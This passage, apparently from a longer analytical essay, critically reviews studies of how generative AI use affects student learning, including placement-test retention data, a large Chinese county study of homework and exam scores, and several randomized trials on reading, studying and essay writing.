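Rismanchian and colleagues give the 0.027 in the main text and the 0.056 in the appendix. Shuffling among questions of similar difficulty is reasonable, since hard and easy questions may follow different trends, but with 66 questions neither version is decisive. The single-drop model gives an odds ratio of 0.82, with an interval of roughly 0.66 to 1.01, and fits the data almost as well as the steady decline. All five results are modest evidence for a fall, and 0.037 and 0.056 are too close to treat one as a discovery and the other as a failure.

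A sample this small also tends to exaggerate any effect it detects. Given the standard error, only an odds ratio of about 0.76 or lower would have been significant at the 5% level, and the estimate was just below that, at 0.75. If the true ratio were 0.85, which would take a student from 80% to 77%, a study of this size would detect a significant fall only about one time in five, and every significant result would overstate the fall.

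Two of the paper's checks offer less support than they appear to. In one, the researchers repeated the analysis using only combinations of question and quarter with at least 100 answers, and report almost the same slope, −0.0265. But 6,698 answers could fill at most 66 of the 1,452 combinations, and probably far fewer. It is hard to see how the slope could stay so close to the original with nearly all the data removed. Perhaps the minimum applied to each question's total over all quarters, but the average total is only about 101, so that rule would probably still remove many questions. Either the description of this check or its reported result needs correcting.

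In the other, the researchers assigned false release dates of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021 and found no effect on retention. The retention data begin in mid-2020, so a decline starting in 2018 and one starting in 2019 are the same straight line over the available quarters, and at least two of the four tests repeat each other.

The data include only nine full quarters before ChatGPT's release, all during the pandemic or the recovery from it. A test for different trends in those quarters found none (p = 0.37), but with so few answers it could easily miss one. Leaving out the quarters up to mid-2021 hardly changes the slope, which is somewhat reassuring, but it also shortens the period before ChatGPT. The robustness tables don't cover the unproctored increase.

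### Different students

The learning-time data come from school and College Algebra courses, while the retention data come from students taking a placement test. The researchers acknowledge that these populations differ and that they can't show that a particular student used AI while practising and later failed a question on the same topic. Toppo writes that under proctoring "the copy-paste behavior vanished", but the researchers observed only a difference in response times, not copying itself.

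Students who take the test under supervision may also differ from those who take it unsupervised. A constant difference would not bias the results, because each group is compared with itself over time. The results could be biased if the mix of students in each group changed, especially if colleges responded to ChatGPT by introducing proctoring.

Suppose students in the proctored group used to get 80% of word problems and 75% of graph problems right. Then several colleges with many students who are still learning English begin proctoring their tests. These new students get 65% of word problems right but do as well as the original group on graph problems. If they make up a third of the enlarged group, its score falls to 75% on word problems and stays at 75% on graph problems. The odds ratio is 0.75, although no student learned less.

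Rismanchian and colleagues write that their comparison relies on differences in proctoring policy within institutions, but their equation has terms only for questions and quarters, not for colleges, so it would not remove this kind of change. An obvious next step would be to compare each college with itself. Proctored response times hardly changed, which is some evidence against both the example above and the earlier one about declining reading skills, because students who struggle to read a problem would probably take longer over it.

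AI can also affect who takes the second test. At a college where the retake is optional, a student who uses a chatbot on the first test may score high enough to skip the retake. The students who take the second test will then differ from those who took it before 2022. It is unclear whether this would raise or lower their scores on word problems.

### Less learning or less practice?

Even if AI caused the proctored fall, students may not have learned less from each problem they practised. The first placement test is usually unproctored. A student who copies answers to its word problems may get credit for topics they don't understand, and ALEKS may then offer less practice on them. The student would do badly on the proctored second test because they skipped those topics, not because they rushed through them with a chatbot. The researchers warn that ALEKS may credit students with knowledge they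 don't have. A college could deal with this by supervising the first test, but that wouldn't help students who copy answers while practising.

The fall could also stem from students' earlier schooling. The paper acknowledges that a placement test reflects all the mathematics a student has learned, as well as experience with tests and the platform. A typical student who entered college in autumn 2025 was in tenth grade when ChatGPT appeared and could have used it for most of high school. Each later group of new students had spent more school years with AI available, which could produce a gradual decline even if nobody used AI between the first and second placement tests.

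"Retention" is a loose name for what the test measures, because there is no fixed delay between learning and testing. According to Campus Technology, the preparation module lasted six weeks when the product launched, so a student might have practised a topic the day before the second test or more than a month earlier, and might first have studied it years before. There was also no test straight after learning, so we can't tell whether students learned less or forgot faster.

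### Other evidence of a loss

The abstract *Evidence of Students Resorting to GenAI* comes closer to linking faster study with weaker knowledge. It measures retention using ALEKS knowledge checks, which later test students on topics they have already learned on the platform. Average retention fell by more than 5% for the 10% of problem types on which students had sped up most, and changed by less than 0.5% for the rest.

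This comparison measures speed and retention on the same problem types, whereas the placement-test analysis has no measure of how students studied. If students could also use AI on the knowledge checks, the true loss in retention is probably larger. But the problem types on which students sped up most may differ in other ways, and the abstract gives no confidence interval or p-value. The comparison also doesn't follow individual students, so those who sped up may not be the ones who forgot.

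Experiments also support the direction of the effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 participants, in which people did worse without AI after only about ten minutes of AI help.

Press responses have mostly accepted the whole argument. Toppo reports the 25% fall in the odds without its uncertainty interval, and FutureEd finds it "difficult to think of another explanation" for the results. That seems right for the response times. For the proctored scores, some loss due to AI is still the most likely explanation, since scores fell on the same kind of problem that students now spend less time on. The size of that loss is very uncertain, and the true odds ratio could easily be closer to 0.85 than to 0.75.

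More data could settle much of this. If one in 30 of the 4.5 million proctored answers came from an extra question, McGraw Hill has logged about 150,000 such answers. Many may be unsuitable for a retention analysis, but using enough of them to quadruple the present sample would roughly halve the uncertainty, giving an estimate of 0.75 an interval of about 0.66 to 0.86. Linking each student's practice times to their later proctored answers would help even more, by showing whether the students who rushed through word problems are the ones who now get them wrong.

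## Homework time and exam scores in a Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. Six to ten months after starting to use generative AI, students spent 30% less time on each homework assignment and scored 18% higher on it, but scored 20% lower on monthly exams. The homework times and closed-book exam scores come from the same schools and largely the same students, so they come closer than the ALEKS records to showing whether the students who rushed through practice are the ones who later got questions wrong.

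AI probably lowered exam scores in this county, though perhaps by somewhat less than 20%. The results for the earliest users are much less reliable because some of them reported starting before ChatGPT existed.

### The county and its records

The county has more than a million people and a GDP per person of just under $6,000. The study covers nine schools with about 90% of the county's secondary students, in classes of 50 to 60. The local education bureau supplied 30 months of exam results, in seven subjects for the lower grades and nine for the upper grades. It also supplied 20 months of weekly homework scores and times for 18,345 students, who download and submit the homework online.

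In June 2025 the bureau asked students when they had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. More than 96% gave valid responses. Reported use had risen from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80%. It jumped in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models.

The researchers scaled all scores so that 100 is the average for students not yet using AI. A 20% fall therefore means a loss of a fifth of that average, which would be 14 marks if the average were 70.

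### Comparing students who started at different times

Students started using AI in different months (staggered adoption), so the researchers made a separate difference-in-differences estimate for each group that started in the same month. Each estimate compares the group's change since the month before it started with the change over the same period among students who had never used AI by June 2025.

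The researchers then averaged the results by time since adoption. A simpler regression might compare new users with students who had started earlier and whose scores were already falling, which would distort the estimate.

The parallel-trends assumption looks reasonable. Before adoption, the exam averages of users and never-users moved together and differed by about 0.2%. The two groups also had similar family backgrounds. However, students in the top third of the initial exam results started using AI two to three months earlier than those in the bottom third.

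| Outcome | Effect 6–10 months after adoption | Average over all months since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Time per assignment, initially 64 minutes | −19 minutes | −12 minutes |
| Homework score | +18% | +11% |
| Monthly exam score | −20% | −13% |

The 95% interval for the exam effect is about −19% to −21%, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The averages in the last column are smaller because they include the first few months, when the effects were still growing.

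Strömberg and colleagues suggest that this start was gradual because students had to learn how to get usable answers out of general-purpose chatbots, and because gaps in their knowledge widened as they handed over more of the course to the chatbots. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high schools, where the chatbot already had the homework questions, exam scores fell by 17% within a single session.

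Teachers write and grade the monthly exams, so they might have made them easier as their students got weaker. The researchers therefore looked at exams that used the same questions across the county, available for grades 9 and 12. The loss on those exams levelled off at about 23%. The researchers also found no sign that non-users did worse in classes with more AI users.

### Why entrance exams respond more slowly

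Students in the county take two high-stakes exams. The Zhongkao, at the end of grade 9, determines which senior high school they can enter, and the Gaokao, at the end of grade 12, determines college admission. In June 2025, AI users scored about 7% lower than non-users on both, according to the difference-in-differences estimates. Their losses on ordinary exams that month were larger, at 14% in grade 9 and 11% in grade 12.

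Strömberg and colleagues attribute the difference to what the exams cover. A monthly exam mostly tests recent lessons, which a student may have studied entirely with AI. The Zhongkao covers three years of lessons, so a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material without it.

Among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, the estimated losses were 24% on the Zhongkao and 18% on the Gaokao. If AI reduced what students learned from each lesson by 20%, and the exam covered three years evenly, the loss would be about 13% after two years of use and 20% after three. The Gaokao estimate falls within that range, but the Zhongkao estimate is above it. One possible reason for the larger loss is that later lessons build on earlier ones, so a student who didn't learn the algebra also learns less from the lessons on functions. Another is that entrance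 exam questions combine topics without indicating which method to use.

These long-run figures are often quoted without the two-year condition. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) presents them as falls in overall student performance. The average user lost 7%, but about a fifth of students did not use AI, so the average loss across all students was closer to 5%.

The entrance-exam evidence is also weaker in general because each student takes the exam only once or twice, so the researchers couldn't check whether users and non-users had been following the same trend. But the 12th-graders who later used AI had scored almost the same on the 2022 Zhongkao as those who never used it.

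### Signs that students handed over their homework

Students who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. The more time they spent, the better they did on both homework and exams. More than half of AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes, faster than even the fastest non-users. They got very high homework marks, consistent with chatbots' accuracy on similar questions, but very low exam marks.

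The researchers classify an AI user who averages under 50 minutes as outsourcing, and one who averages under 45 minutes as fully outsourcing. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% were classified as outsourcing and 50% as fully outsourcing. An earlier version of Riley's essay, *the 50 percent problem*, takes its title from the 50% figure and applies it to all students. The revised version correctly limits it to AI users.

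Nobody watched these students do their homework, so the conclusion that they had AI do it is an inference from their speed and marks. But it is hard to think of another way to finish so quickly, get nearly everything right and then do badly on the exam. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher marks did worse on exams, so a teacher who relied on homework to find struggling students would have picked the wrong ones.

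### Users who spent as long as non-users

Some AI users still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment. They scored similarly on exams to non-users who took equally long, and higher on homework. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that AI didn't reduce learning per hour for these students.

Several commentators took this as good news. According to *the 50 percent problem*, The Economist wrote that AI can boost learning productivity for those who use it intelligently, and Google researcher Blake Richards argued that AI users do as well or better once study time is held constant. Riley replied that holding study time constant removes the main finding. He is right that such a comparison can't measure AI's overall effect, because shorter homework is probably one of the main ways AI reduces learning.

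The claim that AI users do better depends on a spike at the far right of one chart, among users who spent about 75 minutes on homework. Strömberg told Riley that only 20 students had spent that long after adopting AI, and that each did so in only one month.

The claim that they do equally well rests on more data, since 19% of established users spent at least 50 minutes. But students chose how long to work after they had started using AI, so the comparison is not causal. For example, a student named Wei might have spent 75 minutes on each assignment and scored 108 on exams before using AI, then spent 60 minutes and scored 100 with it. Comparing him with Jun, who has never used AI and has always spent 60 minutes and scored 100, would show no difference, even though Wei's score fell by 8 points. This could easily have happened, because almost no established user spent more than 65 minutes, so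 students who used to take longer must have sped up.

The researchers partly address this by showing that users in the 50-to-65-minute range had near-average exam scores before adopting AI, so they were probably not mostly students like Wei. They may still have differed in other ways, such as having parents who checked their work or knowing how to ask a chatbot for an explanation. If knowing how to use AI protected them, rather than the extra time, making the other 81% spend another 15 minutes on homework might achieve little.

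Some users in this range may also have used AI for other things and done their homework themselves. In a footnote, Strömberg and colleagues show that if users and non-users have exactly equal average exam scores, those who used AI for homework must have scored the same as everyone else. But if only a fifth of the group used AI for homework, a 20-point loss among them would lower the group's average by 4 points, which is easy to miss on a chart. The group's higher homework scores suggest that the share was larger than a fifth.

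### Can lost study time explain a 20% fall?

Students in the county study about 42 to 44 hours a week, including 35 in class and 7 to 9 on the main homework assignments. Saving about 20 minutes per assignment cuts that total by 2.2 to 2.8 hours, or only 5–6%. It seems odd that such a small cut would lower exam scores by 20%.

The platform's clock probably understates the loss of learning time, because it also counts time spent waiting or copying. Among AI users, exam scores were about the same whether homework took 20 minutes or 45, which suggests that they learned little in those minutes. A student who has AI do all the work may lose nearly all the learning from 64 minutes of homework, even though the recorded time falls by much less.

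Suppose homework takes up 8 hours of a 43-hour study week, or 19%. Suppose also that the 50% of established users who fully outsource their homework learn nothing from it, and that the other 31% who outsource learn half as much from it as before. As a rough estimate, the average user then loses about two thirds of what they would have learned from homework. If students learn as much from an hour of homework as from an hour of class, that is about 12% of their total learning. If they learn twice as much from an hour of homework, it is about 20%.

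Homework could well teach more per hour than sitting in a class of 55, though nobody has measured the difference here. Strömberg and colleagues cite a 2013 review by Dunlosky and colleagues, which ranks practice testing among the most effective ways to study. They also suggest that students who outsource their work probably use AI for weekday homework and work set in class, and that students who skip this practice may follow the next lesson less well.

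The calculation treats exam marks as proportional to learning, so it understates how much learning is lost when marks fall. A student who learned nothing all term would still get some marks from earlier knowledge and guesses. If that student got 40% of the average score, a 20% fall in marks would mean losing a third of what the term normally adds. It would then be hard to explain the fall by lost homework alone, and some of the loss would have to come from class time or from something other than AI.

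### Subjects, hours of use and age

The losses differ widely between subjects. The third column of the table shows each loss divided by the average SD of the subjects in the group.

| Subjects | Fall in monthly exam score | Fall in single-subject SDs | Students who report using AI for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | 27% | about 0.9 | 30–40% |
| Mathematics and sciences | 22% | about 0.7 | 66% in mathematics, 30–40% in the sciences |
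| English | 17% | about 0.7 | 55% |
| Chinese | 9% | about 0.4 | 30–40% |

Scores in Chinese may have fallen least because students learn their own language over many years, much of it outside school. The result for social sciences is harder to explain, because scores fell most there even though relatively few students reported using AI for those subjects. If 80% of students use AI and 30–40% use it for social sciences, then only 38–50% of AI users do so. If they alone accounted for the average loss of 27%, they would have to lose between 54% and 72% of the average score.

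That is implausible, and Strömberg and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. Students may have understated how many subjects they used AI for, and long-standing users probably used it for more subjects than recent users did. Heavy users may also have begun to neglect school in general, including subjects they didn't use AI for, whether because of AI or for some other reason. Exam results and AI use by subject for the same students would help distinguish these explanations.

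Students who used AI more had larger losses, from 5% for those who reported up to an hour a week to 30% for those who reported five hours or more. We would expect this pattern if AI caused the losses, but students reported their hours at the end of the study, and some may have used AI more because they were falling behind.

The loss was 24% in the lower grades and 17% in the upper grades. Teachers told the researchers that older students do more supervised work and face tighter limits on AI. On ALEKS, by contrast, time on word problems fell most among older students, which the researchers in that study attributed to weaker oversight. In both studies, the age group with less supervision seems to have changed more.

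Scores fell by 24% of the overall average for the top third of students and by 16% for the bottom third. If scores were spread as they were in September 2022, the top third would start at about 112 and the bottom third at about 88, on a scale where the average is 100. Relative to their own starting scores, the two groups lost roughly 21% and 18%, which is a much smaller difference.

### How large is 1.4 standard deviations?

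Strömberg and colleagues also express the 20% fall as 1.4 SD, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, a World Bank commentary by Gabriel Demombynes, compares this drop with a gain of 0.31 SD from AI tutoring in Nigeria, which is less than a quarter as large.

The 1.4 SD figure is based on the spread of all-subject averages, which is narrower than the spread of mathematics scores. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD. This figure is better for comparison with other studies, and by this measure the Nigerian gain is more than a third as large as the Chinese loss. A loss of 0.84 SD is still very large, enough to move a median student to about the 20th percentile. Riley puts American learning losses after the pandemic at about 0.25 SD in mathematics and 0.13 SD in reading.

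The 1.4 SD figure may also be too low, because the researchers divided the fall by the spread of all exam scores in the data, including those that AI had already lowered. Mixing lowered and normal scores increases the spread. In September 2022 the SD was about 10 to 11 points, which would make the same fall 1.8 to 2 SD. The percentage is easier to interpret than any of these figures.

A school could miss a fall of this size at first, because few students used AI. The researchers estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4% in the two school years to June 2024, though the loss reached 9.9% by June 2025. A teacher who sees a student in only one subject also has little reason to suspect anything, because falls this large in a single subject occur in about 4% of monthly records even among non-users.

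### Could something else have lowered the scores?

Demombynes suggests that a personal shock might lead a student both to use AI and to do worse at school. Many Chinese parents leave home to work elsewhere, and their children's grades often fall. If some of those children also turned to chatbots, the effect of their parents' absence would look like an effect of AI.

Strömberg and colleagues reply that such large falls almost never occur without AI. They compared students' scores in one month with their average six to ten months later. Of 212,370 such comparisons among students not affected by AI, only four showed a fall of 12% or more. Most students did not use AI in 2022 and 2023, so any common shock should have lowered their scores too. The World Bank commentary accepts that shocks can't fully explain the falls and says their role is probably very minor.

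Four falls in 212,370 is surprisingly few. Some of these teenagers must have become seriously ill, lost a parent or given up on school. An average over many subjects and several months may hide most such episodes. But the label "not using AI" comes from students' own recollections in June 2025. If students whose grades had collapsed tended to remember starting to use AI around that time, their falls would count as effects of AI instead of appearing in the comparison group.

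A simpler argument against shocks is that about 80% of students ended up using AI. A family crisis can't have hit most of the county's teenagers, and many of them started using AI around the same time, when DeepSeek released new models. Shocks could still matter a lot for the small groups that started early.

### Students who started before ChatGPT

Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, says the study's limitations include self-reported AI use, indirectly measured homework time and a lack of information about the quality of the exams. The limitation about exam quality applies mainly to the monthly exams, since outside experts set the entrance exams and, for those exams, two graders mark each written answer without knowing whose it is.

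The researchers considered two kinds of error in the starting dates. If students gave too late a date, their scores would have begun to fall before it, which did not happen. If they gave too early a date, such as the day they registered an account, the effect would seem to build up slowly but eventually reach the same size. Teachers had told students to look up their registration dates, but nobody checked whether they did.

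Neither error explains the start dates reported by the earliest groups. The researchers found that the effect after five months of use shrank from about −25% in early 2023 to −16% in June 2025. The first of these estimates, for February 2023, covers students who said they had started in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. To check whether a changing mix of students explained the decline, the researchers followed one group throughout and found much the same pattern, but that group said it had started in October 2022, also before the release.

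It is unclear what these students were using. Mainland students could reach ChatGPT only through a VPN, and Doubao, one of the most popular Chinese chatbots in the survey, launched in August 2023. Some students may have been thinking of older apps that find the answer to a photographed question. If they had simply got the date wrong, there is no obvious reason for their scores to fall by a quarter in the months after the date they gave. The pattern would make more sense if their scores fell because of some other problem, which they later associated with starting to use AI.

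Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the effect shrank because students or teachers adapted. If other problems partly caused the early falls, students may instead have recovered from them, and later groups may have contained fewer students in trouble. Riley doubts that the smaller effect is reassuring, because companies now market AI agents that complete whole assignments and more students use AI than before.

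The same doubt affects the long-run entrance-exam results. Students who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, before Doubao's launch, and the researchers report that use stayed low all that year. The losses of 18% and 24% therefore come from a small group whose starting dates are the least believable in the study. These data are weak evidence that losses build up over several years, though the idea is reasonable.

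The June 2025 estimate is much more trustworthy. It covers students who started using AI in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model and an upgrade to Doubao gave them an obvious reason to try it. Many of them started at once, and the tools could do their homework. Their loss after five months, about 16%, is a better guide to what ordinary students lose than the headline 20%, which excludes them because the data end before their sixth month.

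As Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* notes, these findings come from a single study in one country. Homework there is frequent, and exams decide a student's future. Where teachers set less homework, students have less practice to hand over to chatbots and may lose less by doing so. The bureau could learn more by using its records to follow the January 2025 group to later entrance exams. Students who were in grade 7 that month will have taken the Zhongkao by June 2027, after more than two years with capable chatbots.

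## Experiments on reading, study and writing

Students in the Chinese county chose whether to use AI, so users and non-users may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 120 Brazilian undergraduates to prepare a talk either with ChatGPT or without AI. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 5.75 out of 10, compared with 6.85 for the other group. The ChatGPT group had also studied for about 45% less time, which could explain much or all of the gap.

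Other trials of reading, study and writing had more mixed results, partly because the researchers compared AI with different alternatives. On delayed tests, ChatGPT users did about as well as students who had used Google or a textbook, but chatbot users did worse than pupils who had taken notes.

### A talk and a surprise test

Barcaui recruited business students with no formal training in AI and gave each of them a topic in AI or machine learning. They had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation for a group of eight to ten classmates. Sixty students could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4, however they liked. The other 60 could use course notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web search, but no AI. Nobody checked whether they followed this rule. If some used AI anyway, the trial probably understates the effect of using AI.

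The test had 20 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, and students took it under supervision. They didn't know the purpose of the session beforehand, so they had no reason to revise. The 1.1-point gap between the groups is 0.68 SD (95% interval 0.24 to 1.12). About 51% of the ChatGPT group scored 6 or more, compared with 74% of the other group.

Of the 120 students, 35 never took the test, 17 from the ChatGPT group and 18 from the other. The two groups may still have lost different kinds of students. But to close the gap between the groups' average scores, the missing ChatGPT users would have had to score an average of about 2.7 points higher than the missing non-users, which seems unlikely.

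Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, but the study had no test straight after the presentations, so we can't tell whether they forgot faster or had learned less. For the article's forgetting curves, Barcaui assumed that both groups started at 100%.

It is also unclear how preparing one talk could have such a large effect, because the test covered all the topics. If there were ten topics, only two of the 20 questions would be on a student's own topic, worth one point together. Even if every ChatGPT user got both wrong and every non-user got both right, the gap would be smaller than 1.1 points. Barcaui also writes that all the students studied the same set of topics, so perhaps they read well beyond their own. Separate scores for the topic each student presented would help explain the result.

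### Could shorter study explain the gap?

The ChatGPT users reported working an average of 3.2 hours, and the other students 5.8 hours. Barcaui did not record what students did in that time. Each topic was meant to take about 25 to 35 minutes to study, so students probably spent much of the time searching for sources and making slides. ChatGPT may have saved students time on work that would have taught them little.

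Whether the ChatGPT users learned less per hour depends on what students would have scored without studying. Random guessing would give an average of 2 out of 10. From that baseline, the ChatGPT users retained 3.75 points from 3.2 hours of work, or about 1.2 points per hour, while the others retained 4.85 points from 5.8 hours, or about 0.8 per hour. The ChatGPT users learned less per hour only if students would have scored above 4.4 without studying.

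Students with no training in the subject could easily have started below 4.4. However, students usually learn more in the first hour of study than in the sixth, so the shorter sessions would have produced more learning per hour on average even if ChatGPT didn't make any hour more productive.

Barcaui used a regression to estimate the gap between students who had studied for the same amount of time. The estimate was 0.65 points (95% interval 0.19 to 1.11), and Barcaui concludes that ChatGPT harmed retention beyond the effect of the shorter study time.

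The published figures don't support this conclusion. Study time differed so much between the groups that few ChatGPT users had worked as long as a typical non-user. Adjusting for time should therefore have widened the interval around the gap, but the reported interval is narrower than the unadjusted one, which is roughly 0.4 to 1.8. The published means and SDs imply an adjusted interval of about −0.4 to 1.7, so the gap at equal study time could be zero.

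Barcaui's study-time results also contain an error. The reported t-statistic for the difference in hours is 4.92, but the means and SDs imply about 10.8. If the t-statistic is right and the SDs are wrong, the adjusted interval would be about −0.1 to 1.4, which still includes zero.

Errors in students' reported hours probably also made the adjustment too small, as Barcaui acknowledges. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that students who are free to use ChatGPT study less and later remember less, but weak evidence that they learn less per hour of study.

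### ChatGPT, Google, a textbook or no tool

Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*, compared ChatGPT with three alternatives. They gave 123 information-systems students three tasks on data privacy:

- Task 1 was to explain basic ideas, such as what cookies are and what the EU's data protection law requires.
- Task 2 was to advise a company on its website's privacy policy.
- Task 3 was to evaluate a company's privacy notice and suggest improvements.

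For each task, all students had a 50-minute lecture and then a 100-minute lab. In the lab, one group could use only ChatGPT, another only Google and another only a PDF of the course textbook, while a control group had none of these. Everyone then took a quiz without any tools. Three weeks after the last task, they took another unaided test with reworded questions. The table shows each group's average on the quiz, followed by its average on the later test.

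| Group | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (38 students) | 82.6 → 65.5 | 67.9 → 64.5 | 41.2 → 39.9 |
| Google (29) | 79.1 → 67.8 | 66.6 → 63.1 | 41.5 → 40.6 |
| E-textbook (25) | 66.0 → 67.6 | 60.8 → 61.3 | 42.7 → 41.9 |
| No tool (31) | 60.2 → 59.3 | 47.7 → 45.9 | 46.0 → 44.2 |

On Task 1, the ChatGPT group's average fell by 17 points and the Google group's by 11, while the other two groups' averages hardly changed. Akgun and Toker's interaction test, which checks whether the groups' scores changed by different amounts, was significant (p < 0.01).

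On the later test, the ChatGPT users still scored 6 points higher than the group with no tool and within about 2 points of the other two groups, so this result doesn't mean that they ended up knowing less than the others. It also doesn't show that they lost more than the Google users, because the statistical test compares all four groups together.

Forgetting may not account for all of the fall, because the later test used different questions and covered the subject more broadly. A neat list of legal requirements from ChatGPT may have been especially useful for the first quiz.

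Akgun and Toker conclude that the early advantage of ChatGPT and Google on simpler tasks faded, which is right for Task 1 but not clearly for Task 2. On Task 2, the ChatGPT group led the no-tool group by 20 points on the quiz and by 19 on the later test. The interaction test was not significant, so there is no good evidence that this lead shrank. The 95% interval for the later lead, calculated from the published SDs, is about 9 to 29 points.

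On Task 3, the group with no tool had the highest average on both tests. Its lead over the ChatGPT group on the later test was only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. All the students did the tasks in the same order, so the effect of a harder task can't be separated from the effect of having already done two others.

Excluding students may have made the groups less comparable. Of the 152 who agreed to take part, Akgun and Toker excluded 24 who missed some of the work and five who broke the rules. They say they distributed students evenly, which would have put 38 in each group. If so, the ChatGPT group lost nobody and the textbook group lost 13. The students who remained in the textbook group may have been unusually diligent, which would make ChatGPT look worse.

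### A chatbot or a notepad

Note-taking is a harder standard for AI to beat than having no tool, because it is a good way to learn from a text. *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM use with note-taking among 14- and 15-year-olds at seven English schools. The researchers recruited 405 pupils and analysed results for 344, excluding the others mostly because they missed or didn't finish the second session.

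Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis. Every pupil used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for one passage. For the other, 184 pupils took notes without the chatbot and 160 had both the chatbot and a notepad. This let the researchers compare each pupil's results under two methods. They randomized the order of the passages and methods.

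Pupils had to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each passage. Three days later, they took a surprise test without AI.

| Unaided test after three days | Chatbot | Notes | Chatbot | Chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from the text (out of 20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

The first two columns of scores come from the 184 pupils who took notes without the chatbot for one passage, and the last two from the 160 who combined notes with the chatbot.

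Pupils remembered more on all three measures after taking notes than after using the chatbot. Combining the two led to slightly better results on facts and comprehension than using the chatbot alone, but not on free recall.

Study time can't explain much of this. Pupils spent 0.8 minutes (at most 8%) less with the chatbot than with notes, but their scores for facts were 18% lower. Kreijkes and colleagues also found that the results hardly changed when they adjusted for time. Unlike Barcaui's result, this one probably mainly reflects how much pupils learned per minute.

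The test covered only the passage, but pupils often used the chatbot to go beyond it. In the most common type of prompt, they asked for more detail or background, such as "why did it take so long to free nelson mandela". They would get no credit for learning the answer, whereas pupils taking notes were more likely to concentrate on the material in the test. The chatbot may therefore have been better for learning about apartheid in general but worse for learning the 385-word passage. However, about 10% of prompts had nothing to do with the task, so some of the time was wasted.

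Taking notes while using the chatbot may have helped so little because many pupils had the chatbot write the notes. For about a quarter of them, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes matched the chatbot's text. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest having pupils talk to the chatbot before taking notes without it, or blocking them from pasting text into the notepad.

Although note-taking worked better, more pupils in the group that tried each method separately preferred the chatbot (42%) to notes (27%). They also rated the chatbot as more helpful for understanding and learning the text. The pupils were much more used to taking notes than to studying with AI, so practice with AI might narrow the gap.

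### Quoting one's own essay

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on AI and essay writing. The experiment attracted attention mainly for its recordings of brain activity, but it also included a simple memory test. The researchers recruited 54 people, mostly students, from five universities in the Boston area and gave them 20 minutes to write each essay. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used web search without AI answers and 18 used no tools.

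Right after the first essay, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from it. None of the ChatGPT users quoted one correctly, compared with 15 of the search users and 16 of those without tools. At the second session, when everyone expected the question, 14 ChatGPT users quoted correctly, compared with 16 in each of the other groups. At the third session, 12 ChatGPT users and 16 in each of the other groups did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people.

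The large gap in the first session therefore seems to reflect how much attention people had paid to the wording. Most of the ChatGPT users could remember a sentence once they had a reason to. People can also be expected to have trouble quoting sentences they didn't write.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues argue in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) that reciting one sentence is a poor measure of learning and that understanding matters more. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants to summarise their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the results. Stanković and colleagues estimate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants.

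In an optional fourth session, 18 participants returned and switched from ChatGPT to no tools, or the reverse. This could have shown whether earlier AI use made people worse at writing alone, but Stanković and colleagues point out that the paper contradicts itself about which group was better at quoting. The session can't settle the question until the researchers correct this.

A small trial with a longer delay found no sign of harm. In *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, 50 undergraduates wrote one essay with or without a language model and another without AI two weeks later. The average score on the second essay was 6.50 for those who had used AI and 6.23 for those who hadn't. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.1 points worse with AI to 1.6 points better, so the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

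### What AI is compared with

Whether AI appears to help or harm retention depends heavily on what the comparison group does. The table gives the difference between AI users and each comparison group on the delayed tests, in SDs, calculated from the published averages. A positive number means the AI users did better.

| Comparison | Trial and delay | AI users' difference in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | Akgun and Toker, at least 3 weeks | +0.28 (Task 1), +0.90 (Task 2), −0.27 (Task 3) |
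| Google | Akgun and Toker, at least 3 weeks | −0.10, +0.07, −0.05 |
| E-textbook | Akgun and Toker, at least 3 weeks | −0.09, +0.15, −0.13 |
| Taking notes | Kreijkes and colleagues, 3 days | −0.48 (facts), −0.36 (comprehension) |
| Any source except AI | Barcaui, 45 days | −0.68 |

On Task 2, the ChatGPT users scored far higher than students who had no tool, but about the same as students who had Google or a textbook. The no-tool group had to rely on a lecture and what they already knew, so their low score probably shows the benefit of having some source of information, which isn't specific to AI.

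Barcaui's non-AI group had much the same sources as Akgun and Toker's Google and textbook groups, but in Barcaui's trial the ChatGPT users did clearly worse than the non-AI group. One likely reason is that Akgun and Toker gave every group the same 100-minute lab, while Barcaui's students could stop as soon as they had a talk ready. The trials also differed in subject, task and delay before testing, so time may not be the whole explanation.

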